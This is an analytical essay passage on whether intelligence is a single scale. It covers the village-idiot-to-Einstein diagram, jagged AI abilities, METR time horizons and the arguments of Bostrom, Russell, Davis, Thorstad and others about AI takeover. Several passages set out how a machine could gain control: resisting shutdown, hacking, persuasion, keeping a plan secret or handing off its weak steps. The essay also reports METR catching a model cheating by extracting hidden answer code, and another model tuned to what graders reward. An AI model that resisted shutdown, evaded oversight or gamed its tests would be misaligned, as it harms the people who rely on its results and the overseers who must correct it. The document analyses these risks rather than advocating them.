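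These dates also measure how long researchers took to find better methods, and a single program can improve much faster. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version that learned only by playing against itself, started with random moves. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. This is the best evidence that a machine can cross the human range almost at once, but it happened in a game with exact rules and unlimited practice, after half a century of research on Go programs.

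### Alexander's four explanations

In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2017) found both Yudkowsky's diagram and Grace's histories convincing and looked for ways to reconcile them.

Grace's own explanation is that harmful mutations arise in every generation and make some brains work worse than others. You can often make a machine worse by breaking a random part, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. In the same way, the differences between people may reveal little about how hard it is to build a better mind. Alexander accepted that this could explain why people vary, but still asked how AI could take so long to cross the human range if the distance from a mouse to an average person is immeasurably greater.

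Alexander's second explanation is that brains are not built for chess. He imagined a child whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only the game Minecraft. When she needs a calculator, she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it is extremely slow despite the computer's power. People who play chess badly may be using their brains in a similarly roundabout way, while good players use theirs more directly. This would explain why the first chess programs could already match beginners. But he saw driving as a counterexample, because people's brains are well suited to it, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best.

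A third possibility is that machines do not spend long at the human level in any single ability. They may be far above people in some parts of a task and far below in others, so only their average is near the human level. Self-driving cars, for example, had faster reflexes than people but coped worse with ice or animals on the road. Alexander thought this was true but found it surprising that the average fell within the human range so often. One reader replied that people hold contests against computers only in tasks where both sides have a chance, and not in tasks like compiling spreadsheets.

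The last explanation is that the human range really is wide. Alexander imagined a zoological IQ on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that started at zero and gained 4 points a year would reach the chimpanzee after five years, the village idiot seven and a half years later, and Einstein 37 and a half years after that.

Those scores are invented, and real measurements don't settle the matter. The encephalization quotient, which relates the size of an animal's brain to the size of its body, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger than the step from chimpanzee to person if we divide (a factor of five against three), but smaller if we subtract (2 points against 5). Alexander did not know which comparison was right. Nobody can know without a theory of how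 intelligence depends on brain size, and the lack of one also makes the distances in Yudkowsky's diagram hard to defend.

If the human range is wide, steadily improving AI would take a long time to cross it in scientific planning or political skill, as it did in chess. But if evolution produced such a wide range in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists. Alexander compared intelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding more hydrogen. He acknowledged that AI had not progressed this way up to 2017.

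### The dispute over language models

In 2025 a user on X wrote that recent years had shown the diagram to be "completely wrong". Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". He added that the distance was less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year journey, or about five years. He also thought AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024.

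Readers of the discussion site LessWrong disagreed about what Yudkowsky had conceded, because the diagram has no labelled axes. Some read it as a claim about calendar time, that AI would need only hours or days to get from the village idiot's level to Einstein's. Others read it as a claim about the space of possible minds. On that reading, if the region between the two men is tiny, it is surprising that so many language models have landed in it and stayed there. A third group thought Yudkowsky's point was the vast room above Einstein, which no existing system can test. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant calendar time. He said he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", and had not been talking about the space above Einstein.

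The prediction has failed for language models as a claim about calendar time, even if they began crossing the human range only with GPT-4o in May 2024. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, OpenAI's Noam Brown claimed only that it surpasses top human intelligence "in some domains" (Mowshowitz 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). Two and a half years is still very fast compared with the crossing in chess.

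The claim about the space of minds is more plausible if it is about design. One defender pointed out that leading models and their weaker rivals have much the same architecture and training methods, just as Einstein and the village idiot have much the same brain. But this also shows that small differences in design can accompany large differences in ability, which was always the weakness in inferring similar ability from similar brains.

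Another defence is that progress in language models slows because they learn by imitating human writing. They quickly reach the level of ordinary writing, but examples of brilliant thinking are much harder to collect. On this view, an AI that learned in some other way might not slow down at all. A critic replied that measured progress had not slowed when models reached the level of ordinary writing and had, if anything, sped up. Board games also count against this defence, since chess programs that searched through moves instead of copying people still took decades to cross the human range.

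One participant said that language models are well below the village idiot in many important ways and already past Einstein in others. If so, one has to ask when each ability entered or left the human range, because it makes little sense to ask this about AI as a whole.

### Uneven profiles

This pattern got its usual name from a 2023 field experiment. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 758 employees of the Boston Consulting Group do realistic consulting work, some with GPT-4 and some without. In one set of 18 tasks, the consultants had to invent and market a new shoe. Those with GPT-4 finished 12 per cent more tasks and worked 25 per cent faster, and graders rated their answers about 40 per cent better.

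In another task, the consultants used a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. Details in the notes changed what the figures seemed to mean. About 84 per cent of the consultants without GPT-4 gave the right answer, compared with only 60 to 70 per cent of those with it. The two kinds of work looked about equally hard to a consultant, and the researchers called the boundary between them a "jagged technological frontier". Because they tested people using GPT-4 rather than GPT-4 alone, some of the errors may have come from consultants trusting it too readily.

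Models newer than GPT-4 are uneven too. According to Exame's *IA resolve questões de nível PhD, mas erra ao ler um relógio* (2026), Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 describes a leading model that solves graduate physics problems but reads analogue clocks correctly only about half the time. Reading one requires finding the hands, telling them apart, judging their angles and combining the two. Photographs of clocks online mostly show a few standard times, such as ten past ten, so a model can memorise how those times look without learning to work out the time from the hands.

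A 2025 LessWrong post, *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, used such contrasts to argue against drawing people and AI on one line. In its example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 401 words when asked for exactly 269, though the same model could write computer code and speak dozens of languages, a combination no human upbringing could produce. One reader replied that AI would probably go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years. A single line would then describe the trend reasonably well, even if it described no particular model. This reply fairly defends the line as a summary of change over decades, but the post objected to placing current AI at a single point on it.

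### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, doesn't place models within the human range. It measures them by how long their tasks take people, an idea its researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that one can write as:

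chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, H is the 50 per cent time horizon, and b is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance of success is one half. The horizon is measured in human working time, and a model that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person.

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50 per cent horizon was about 12 hours and the 80 per cent horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes. These figures imply that b is about 0.6 and that the 90 per cent horizon is about 18 minutes. If b were 2, the 80 per cent horizon would be about 6 hours. The horizons are far apart because success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so the model fails at some short tasks and succeeds at some very long ones.

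Results for individual tasks show the same unevenness. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time at about a third of these tasks, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks that take people a similar amount of time can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for a model, even when nearly all of them are about software.

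METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the benchmark has few very long tasks, and that METR has often had to guess how long those take a person. Once a model solves most of the tasks, a handful of results determine where its curve passes 50 per cent. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. For Opus 4.6, Cotra gives an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

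Cheating also makes a model's horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than it had caught any other public model tested with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured horizon depends heavily on how METR detects and scores such attempts. The full title of METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

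The time horizon is itself a single scale, based on a set of tasks mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, its estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rose from about three hours to about four. METR found that horizons in other fields grew similarly fast but differed greatly in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, so a model might manage minutes of work in one field and days in another.

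Hours at least have equal units and a true zero, so it makes sense to say a horizon has doubled. But an eight-hour task isn't necessarily twice as hard as a four-hour one, and doubling the horizon is not the same as doubling intelligence. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. METR says even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, partly because most work involves other people and is less clearly defined than the tasks METR uses.

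### Benchmark tasks and real work

Data from inside AI companies suggest much shorter time horizons for ordinary work. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how often their models completed real tasks for their own staff. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) calculates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Forecasters who use the Epoch Capabilities Index to extend METR's results to newer models get task lengths 41 times Google's and 33 times OpenAI's.

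Part of this difference arises because METR compares the models with skilled professionals who are new to each project. A specialist who knows the work might be up to ten times as fast. If that accounts for a factor of ten, a factor of three or four remains. Messier work probably explains some of the rest. The choice of tasks may too, since employees who find a model useful start giving it harder work, which keeps the measured success rate down.

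Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Four months is a short period, but if the slower growth continues, METR's chart will become a worse guide to progress in ordinary work.

### Whether weaknesses close, move or last

Many of the failures critics have pointed out did not last long. A reader of the LessWrong post gave the 269-word task to OpenAI's o3, which succeeded. The post's author also mocked Gemini for being unable to finish a Pokémon game, but had to add a correction because Gemini had finished one. The best score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent within months.

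These cases show that developers can fix almost any failure that someone can state clearly and score. They are weaker evidence that models' abilities are becoming more even overall, because developers can target well-known failures. A model that now counts words correctly may still fail at a similar task that nobody has publicised.

The argument that AI's weaknesses move comes mostly from experienced users. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultants' experiment, tried an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a range of projects and concluded in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that its weaknesses no longer consist of simple errors. He asked it to create an enjoyable version of a demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a childish game in which the reader had to ring bells. The model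 fixed each problem within minutes of his complaint, but it detected none of them itself.

Mollick also had the model write an original research paper. He thought its design was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students, but the paper ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. These are one user's impressions, formed without a scoring scheme, and he admits that it is sometimes hard to tell a weakness from a difference in taste or from poor instructions. Such weaknesses could outlast the older ones because developers cannot easily score judgment automatically, the way they can count words.

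A weakness can also return in a later model. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted, a fault he thought models no longer had. He suspects it has become good at producing what an automatic grader would reward. If he is right, training for measurable success made this model's abilities more uneven.

The best evidence for a lasting weakness concerns reliability. ShellBench, a benchmark from late 2026, tests AI agents on personal errands in a simulated world of emails, calendars, receipts and phishing attempts. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, the researchers ran every task three times under identical conditions. The top scorer, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. In 79.5 per cent of attempts at one task, the agents overlooked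 that a child needed picking up from school. The report gives no score for people, who also make mistakes, so it shows that the agents are unreliable but not how far they fall below a human assistant.

Both lists of examples are also selective. Test designers drop tasks that every model can do and look for ones that still cause trouble, so there will be new failures to report even while models improve at everything. Lists of failures that developers have fixed leave out failures that nobody retested. A fairer check would be to give new models and people the same long, varied, secret list of tasks every year.

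### Passing the average and closing the last gap

"AI has reached the human level" can mean that its average ability has passed the human average, or that it has no important weakness left. These can happen years apart. Suppose people score 60 in each of ten areas, and a machine's scores are 20, 25, 30 and so on up to 65. If every score rises by 5 points a year, the machine's average passes the human average after three and a half years, but its weakest score takes eight years to reach 60. If the weakest score stayed at 20 while the others rose at that rate, the average would still pass 60 after about four years.

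With the same figures, both sides could be partly right about the crossing. If people range from 55 to 65 in each area, the machine crosses the human range in any one area in only two years, the kind of quick crossing Yudkowsky expected. But eleven years pass between its strongest ability entering the range and its weakest leaving it. Its average is inside the range for only about two of those years, and even midway through them, eight of its ten abilities are outside the range, four above and four below. This is the third of Alexander's four explanations, and the one that later evidence from language models best supports.

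An AI's remaining weaknesses matter less if someone else can make up for them. Mollick told Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn him $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It produced a plan that would have impressed him from a team of MBA students, but he doubted that it could run the company alone. He thought he could make a real attempt at the business if a person spent a few hours a week doing what the model couldn't. The company could not run without human help until the model's weakest necessary skill was good enough.

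## Whether warnings about AI need a single scale

A business that needs a few hours of human help each week is still under human control. The most serious warnings about AI concern machines that would no longer need such help and that people could not stop. These warnings are usually based on the claim that machines will be more intelligent than people. If that claim makes sense only on a single scale, every objection to the scale is also a reason to doubt the warnings.

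### Where the usual argument uses a ranking

*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the usual reasoning that superintelligent systems may have preferences that conflict with human existence, and that their superior intelligence will give them the power to end it. The table divides this reasoning into five premises, which together imply that people may lose control of these systems. It also shows where each premise relies on a ranking and how to restate it without one.

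| Premise | Use of a ranking | Version without a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will build machines more intelligent than people | Places machines above people on a scale | Developers will build machines better than people at the abilities that confer control |
| In a conflict, the more intelligent side usually gets its way | Assumes that power follows the order of intelligence | A lead in those abilities outweighs the machines' weaknesses and people's other advantages |
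| A machine at any level of intelligence can have almost any aim | Only in the word "level" | A machine can have those abilities and almost any aim |
| Some machines will have aims that conflict with people's, and will seek resources and resist shutdown to achieve them | None | The same |
| Machines will pull ahead too fast for people to respond | In its usual support, an explosion of general intelligence | Machines will gain those abilities before people learn to limit their use |

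The premise that a machine can have almost any aim is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Some Kantian philosophers disagree because they think greater rationality brings a better understanding of morality. Bostrom's wording mentions levels of intelligence, but the thesis doesn't depend on them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the thesis with an example that involves only driving ability in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), an article drawn from his book *Human Compatible*. Making a self-driving car a better driver won't cause it to refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

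The premise about resources and shutdown doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence either. Money and computers help with almost any goal, and a machine can't pursue its goal once someone has switched it off. Russell concludes from this that a machine will protect itself even if nobody gives it a survival instinct.

### Abilities that confer control

Bostrom had already described most of what the rebuilt argument requires. He listed "cognitive superpowers" that would help a machine take control, including strategic planning, social manipulation, computer hacking, technology research and making money. According to *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024), Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 version of the argument replaces these with more ordinary assets: hacking ability, financial resources, coordination, social influence and access to weapons.

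Researchers can test such abilities one by one, without first deciding how much each counts towards intelligence. They can check whether a program finds security holes that professionals miss, or whether it persuades more people than a trained campaigner does. The list also explains why some superhuman machines are harmless. Russell mentions the argument that nobody needs to worry about superhuman AI, because calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. He thinks this hardly merits refutation, but it is easy to refute with the rebuilt argument, since skill at arithmetic confers almost no control over anything.

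Russell also writes that people can no more "just switch off" a superintelligent machine than they can beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by putting stones on the right squares. AlphaGo is better than people only at Go, so his comparison shows that a narrow lead is enough to win when the contest stays within the machine's speciality. Outside the game, though, people could easily stop AlphaGo by unplugging the computer. A machine that can plan, persuade and break into other computers is harder to stop because those skills are useful in many kinds of contest, including attempts to switch it off.

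Warnings about AI need more evidence if they don't assume a single scale. Someone who believes in the scale can say that a machine far enough ahead of people will be better at everything that matters. Without it, one has to show that machines will gain each necessary ability and that weaknesses elsewhere won't stop them. The general factor in language models provides some of this evidence. If models that improve at coding also tend to improve at planning and persuasion, several of the abilities that confer control may emerge at around the same time. Used this way, the single scale helps to forecast the danger. If it fits poorly, the forecast is less certain, but the danger could still be real.

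Thorstad welcomes arguments like Carlsmith's but thinks they face three hurdles that Bostrom's argument avoids. If powerful machines emerge slowly, rivals have time to compete with them and people have time to respond, so one machine is less likely to dominate the world. If the machines lack extraordinary powers, it is harder to show that they could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Thorstad notes that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably not cause such a catastrophe. And if the danger is distant, safety research based on today's systems may not apply to later ones, and future generations may be better placed to deal with it.

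The hurdle about domination matters less if people can lose control to many machines at once. If thousands of companies let AI systems manage their money, staff and computers, people could find it impossible to withdraw those powers even though no single system dominated the others. The point about catastrophe is harder to answer. A lasting loss of control over important institutions would be very bad even if it didn't cause extinction, and an argument that people will lose control in this way does not establish that they will go extinct.

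Russell answers the point about delay by comparing AI to an asteroid. If astronomers found one that would hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because the right time to start depends on how long the solution takes. His reply works for a danger people can already describe, but Thorstad worries that they may prepare for the wrong kind of system. For example, someone might once have designed safeguards for programs built from logical rules and found them useless for neural networks.

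### Warnings that accept many dimensions

Some of the best-known people warning about AI say that intelligence is not a single quantity. Yudkowsky and Soares answer "No" in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power, since progress can run into bottlenecks and plateaus, but they see no reason why AI's limits should lie close to the human range. Animal intelligence is complicated too, they write, and yet there is a clear gap between people and chimpanzees. A similar gap could open between machines and people.

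This answer means the warning doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's old diagram of the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein. There can be a large gap between two kinds of mind even if other minds can't all be placed on the same scale and humans differ widely in intelligence. The gap between chimpanzees and humans is only one case, though. It shows that such gaps are possible, but not how likely engineers are to produce one or which abilities would create it.

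Russell replies more directly to Kevin Kelly, who had called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He agrees with the pluralists that we cannot rank all people strictly by intelligence, and says that comparing the intelligence of AlphaGo with that of Google's search engine is "quite meaningless". He adds that a machine could exceed people in every relevant dimension, but says his reply does not depend on this. His example is the chimpanzee, which probably has better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, people are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, but chimpanzees still survive only because people allow it.

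The detail about memory is doubtful. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee recalled the positions of briefly flashed numerals better than university students did, but later researchers found that people could match him after practice. Still, any mental ability in which another species beats people would support Russell's point that one species can control another's future without being better at everything. A bat's interpretation of sonar is a less disputed example.

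If Kelly replied that this concerns power and that "smarter" remains meaningless, his essay would only be about the definition of a word and would no longer answer the people at his talks, who were worried about extinction. Scott Alexander observes in *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2020) that Russell defends a much weaker claim than Bostrom does. Russell doesn't assume a very fast takeoff, only that AI will at some point become smarter than people if technology keeps advancing.

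Daniel Reeves, who writes the newsletter AGI Friday, has partly retreated from his claim that the human range of intelligence is a narrow band that AI might jump across before anyone noticed. In *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, he responds to readers who objected that AI's abilities are too uneven to fit this picture. He treats the single dimension as a simplification and cites the parody about supersized machines. He defines the arrival of AGI as the point when people can no longer find ways in which AI is less capable than they are. It may be hard to say exactly when this happens, just as it is hard to name the day a growing child becomes smarter than a chimpanzee.

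This definition is stricter than his warning requires. Reeves admits that even an adult human is not smarter than a chimpanzee in every way, and says his argument doesn't depend on such complete superiority. He fears AI acquiring people's ability to reshape the world, which they use to irrigate deserts, wipe out diseases and change the climate. People didn't have to match all of chimpanzees' advantages before those advantages stopped mattering. By the same reasoning, AI could become dangerous while it still had obvious deficiencies, and so before it met his definition of AGI.

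Reeves developed the argument with the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who began as his opponent. They largely converged, and Reeves now thinks it mostly doesn't matter whether AI jumps past the human range or moves through it gradually. Gradual progress might give people more opportunities to shut AI down, or it might accustom them to the danger. Easwaran noted that both Dario Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, avoid the term AGI and prefer to name the capabilities that concern them.

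### Weaknesses that last

A comment under the post, apparently by Easwaran, predicts that however skilled AI systems become, they will always do some things that look incredibly dumb to people and are bad for the systems themselves. It gives the example of Elon Musk, who in the writer's view is not dumb but keeps falling for conspiracy theories that suit his peculiarities. Capable systems may learn to avoid situations that expose their weaknesses, as people learn to turn on the light before entering a dark room. But a system that attempts something very large will run into tasks it does very badly. The writer expects the danger to remain but to look stranger than in most stories, where the AI solves every problem smoothly.

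A machine that was good at most of what it needed to gain control could still usually fail because of one lasting weakness. Suppose its plan has four steps. It has a 95 per cent chance of breaking into the necessary computers, a 90 per cent chance of persuading someone to help and a 90 per cent chance of raising the money, but only a 10 per cent chance of keeping the plan secret. If the steps are independent, the whole plan succeeds about 8 per cent of the time.

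The plan's chance of success would rise to about 46 per cent if the machine could pass the secret part to a person or another program with a 60 per cent chance of success. If ten such machines each tried the original plan independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 55 per cent. But the attempts would hardly be independent in practice, because people who caught the first machine would look for the next. A lasting weakness therefore offers most protection when the machine can't get around it and people learn from each failed attempt.

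The comment is right that uneven abilities change the form of the danger, but they may also reduce it, perhaps by a lot. A warning that lists only what AI does better than people leaves out the weaknesses that could make it less dangerous.

### Davis on intelligence and power

The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) reviewed Bostrom's book in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* and rejected the inference from intelligence to power. He also objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a quantity with a well-defined, one-dimensional value. Davis expected Bostrom to call this a simplification, but thought important parts of the argument were much weaker without that assumption, especially the expectation that AI will pass quickly from human to superhuman intelligence.

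Davis then asked why greater intelligence should bring a corresponding increase in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence's advantage over people to a person's advantage over a mouse. Davis suggested that it might instead resemble an elephant's advantage over a mouse, since elephants have much larger brains but don't control the lives of mice. He added that humanity's spectacular gain in power followed a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity, while a much larger earlier increase had no such effect.

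This history is good evidence that power does not rise in proportion to intelligence, but it is less reassuring than Davis suggested. If power can stay flat through a long period of improvement in intelligence and then rise steeply after a small further gain, people can't conclude that slightly better machines will be harmless just because today's are.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, replied in February 2015 with *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. The reply says that the warning does not depend on a single dimension of intelligence, and quotes Bostrom's remark that one could represent a mind's abilities as a surface in a space with many dimensions. It adds that Bostrom never claims that every gain in intelligence brings an equal gain in power, and that a machine need not be all-powerful to have a decisive advantage, just as people's limited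 powers are enough to decide what happens to chimpanzees.

Davis and MIRI are both partly right, since Bostrom uses the scale to support two claims. The first is that AI would climb rapidly from the village idiot to Einstein, and as Davis said, there is much less reason to expect this without the scale. The second, that machines could outdo people in the abilities that confer control, does not depend on the scale.

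They also disagreed about speed. Davis wrote that running faster only saves time, since a slower machine can do anything that a machine ten times as fast can do if its owner waits ten times as long. MIRI answered that saving time is the kind of advantage that worries Bostrom. A group of AI scientists who thought a million times faster than people could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and about 2,700 years in a day. In a conflict, the slower side can't simply wait. If a defender needs ten days to find a security hole and an attacker needs one, the attacker can use it before the defender finds it.

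However, MIRI's figures cover only thinking, and MIRI admits in its reply that a scientist who needs a particle accelerator has to wait for someone to build it. If each round of a project takes a day of thought and a day of experiment, thinking a million times faster only shortens the round from two days to just over one. Davis's objection is therefore weak for tasks such as computer intrusion, which happen almost entirely inside computers, and stronger for tasks that depend on the physical world.

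Part of this dispute arises because "intelligence" has more than one meaning. A comment on the forum post *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* distinguishes individual cognitive abilities, such as memory, from the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and says Yudkowsky means the latter. In that sense, intelligence brings power almost by definition, but engineers may not be able to build much more of it. If intelligence means memory, speed or test scores, it is easier to build, but someone still has to show that it brings power, which is the step Davis asked about. An argument skips that step if it uses this sense to claim that machines will be more intelligent and the other sense to claim that they will be powerful.

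Davis also attacked a premise that doesn't involve ranking intelligence. He argued that a machine that manipulates people must understand what they consider moral, and he could not see why it would then be hard to make the machine follow that morality. MIRI replied that someone can understand a stranger's motives without adopting them. Davis still accepted that general AI is potentially dangerous. He wanted well-understood conventional programs to control power grids and nuclear weapons, and he wanted an off switch that a machine can't block. He also had no objection to rules that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence. In his article, Davis was criticizing Bostrom's scenario more than arguing against precautions.

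### Narayanan and Kapoor on tools

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) make a broader case against the step from intelligence to power. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They replace the idea of intelligence with capability, meaning what a system can do, and power, meaning how far it can change its surroundings. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

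Narayanan and Kapoor hold that people's power comes mainly from their tools and knowledge. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors before farming, who could not change the climate or leave the planet. If better tools can raise human power this much, AI can raise it further, provided people decide what the AI may do.

The comparison with chimpanzees faces a serious difficulty. For most of their history, people with modern brains lived in small bands and had nothing like their present control over other species, so a better brain was not sufficient for that control. Even *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats resources and coordination as separate from intelligence.

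Brains were still necessary, because a chimpanzee with access to a laboratory could do nothing useful there. The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI systems can use people's tools. A program that can write code, read contracts and operate a bank account benefits from centuries of human invention as soon as it has access to those tools. The tools therefore protect people only as long as people control that access.

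In 2026, AI agents with uneven abilities intruded on real computer systems, so a machine does not have to match people at everything to gain unauthorized access. The intrusions do not show that such agents could keep that access once people tried to remove them, or use it to run anything important.

People may also give the access away. The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* describes an interview in which Narayanan foresees that the heads of companies could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI systems. A chief executive who did this might keep the legal right to overrule the system but lose the ability to judge when to do so. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to a different step in the essay, the inference that AI continues the pattern of earlier technologies because its effects will arrive gradually. Gradual effects can still lead to an unusual outcome, since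 people can hand over control one decision at a time.

Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome they expect, without trying to estimate probabilities. A median forecast can't refute a warning about a less likely disaster, just as a homeowner who expects no fire may still need insurance. They still have a reason for restraint, because they think drastic measures meant to control a superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology, for example by worsening inequality. People who disagree with them about the risks still have to consider that possible harm.

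### Feedback through AI research

Good's intelligence explosion is the remaining argument that uses a single scale, but the feedback behind it needs only skill at AI research. The philosopher David Chalmers gave a version with this weaker assumption in 2010. People may create systems that program better than they do, and those systems may create others that program better still. If programming ability goes along with various other reasoning abilities, those abilities will grow too. MIRI finds Chalmers's version more plausible than Bostrom's.

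Thorstad criticizes the idea of an intelligence explosion without relying on pluralism. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. But he doubts that their intelligence will then keep accelerating until it is many times greater. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom presents his equations only as illustrations, but Thorstad says that any claim of growth nearly this fast needs very strong evidence.

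Chalmers argued that a small difference in design ability, such as that between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person, leads to a large difference in what they design. Thorstad replies that one example from the early days of computing can't show that growth will continue after the easy discoveries are gone. He also accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent and yet unable to design a computer. This second objection is a good reason to state the feedback argument in terms of research skill, but it doesn't count against an argument already stated that way.

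Thorstad's main evidence is that good ideas become harder to find. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014, but research became eighteen times less productive, so companies had to put far more effort into each doubling. Thorstad also warns of bottlenecks. If programmers can speed up nine tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast.

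An intelligence explosion can still happen if new ideas become harder to find, because the researchers are improving too. Suppose an AI system does AI research, and each doubling of its research speed takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before. The first doubling takes 12 months. The system then works twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2, or 9 months. In the last column, one tenth of the original work consists of experiments that nobody can speed up.

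| Doubling | Work needed | Months, no bottleneck | Months, with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| 6 | 7.6 | 2.8 | 11.7 |
| 7 | 11.4 | 2.1 | 15.6 |

Without a bottleneck, each doubling is quicker than the last even though it is harder. If each doubling needed three times as much work as the one before, the doublings would take 12, 18 and 27 months, and growth would slow from the start. That ideas are getting harder to find doesn't show whether growth will speed up or slow down.

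The bottleneck supports Thorstad's doubt about sustained acceleration, since the doublings take longer after the fourth. But by the end of the seventh, after a little over six years, the system does its own part of the research 128 times as fast as at the start. Growth that stalls can still leave machines far ahead of people in the skill that grew. Denying an unlimited explosion is therefore not enough to dismiss the warning, though slower growth would give people more time to respond.

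Thorstad also argues that performance improves much more slowly than the computers behind it. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in players' Elo ratings. But whether growth looks linear depends on the unit. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of about 10 to 1 in the player's favor, and a lead of 800 means about 100 to 1. A program that gained 400 points every ten years would show linear growth in its rating and exponential growth in its odds against a fixed opponent. Claims that growth is slow therefore need a meaningful unit, as do claims that it is explosive. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure of performance that consistently grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, which appeared a year after his paper, is one candidate.

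The feedback argument avoids this problem if research speed is the unit, because one can count how much research a system completes in a month, but the argument then concerns only research. MIRI says the danger of an explosion depends partly on whether improvements in programming spread to the other abilities people care about or leave them far behind. Language models have tended to improve at many things together, which makes some spread likely. But a computer can often score experiments in AI research, and it is much harder to score success at persuading a hostile official or carrying out a secret plan over several years. So a system could become very fast at designing other AI systems while its skill at politics hardly changed. It might then be dangerous mainly through the systems it built, which people would still have a chance to inspect before using them.

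## How the single scale appears in public warnings

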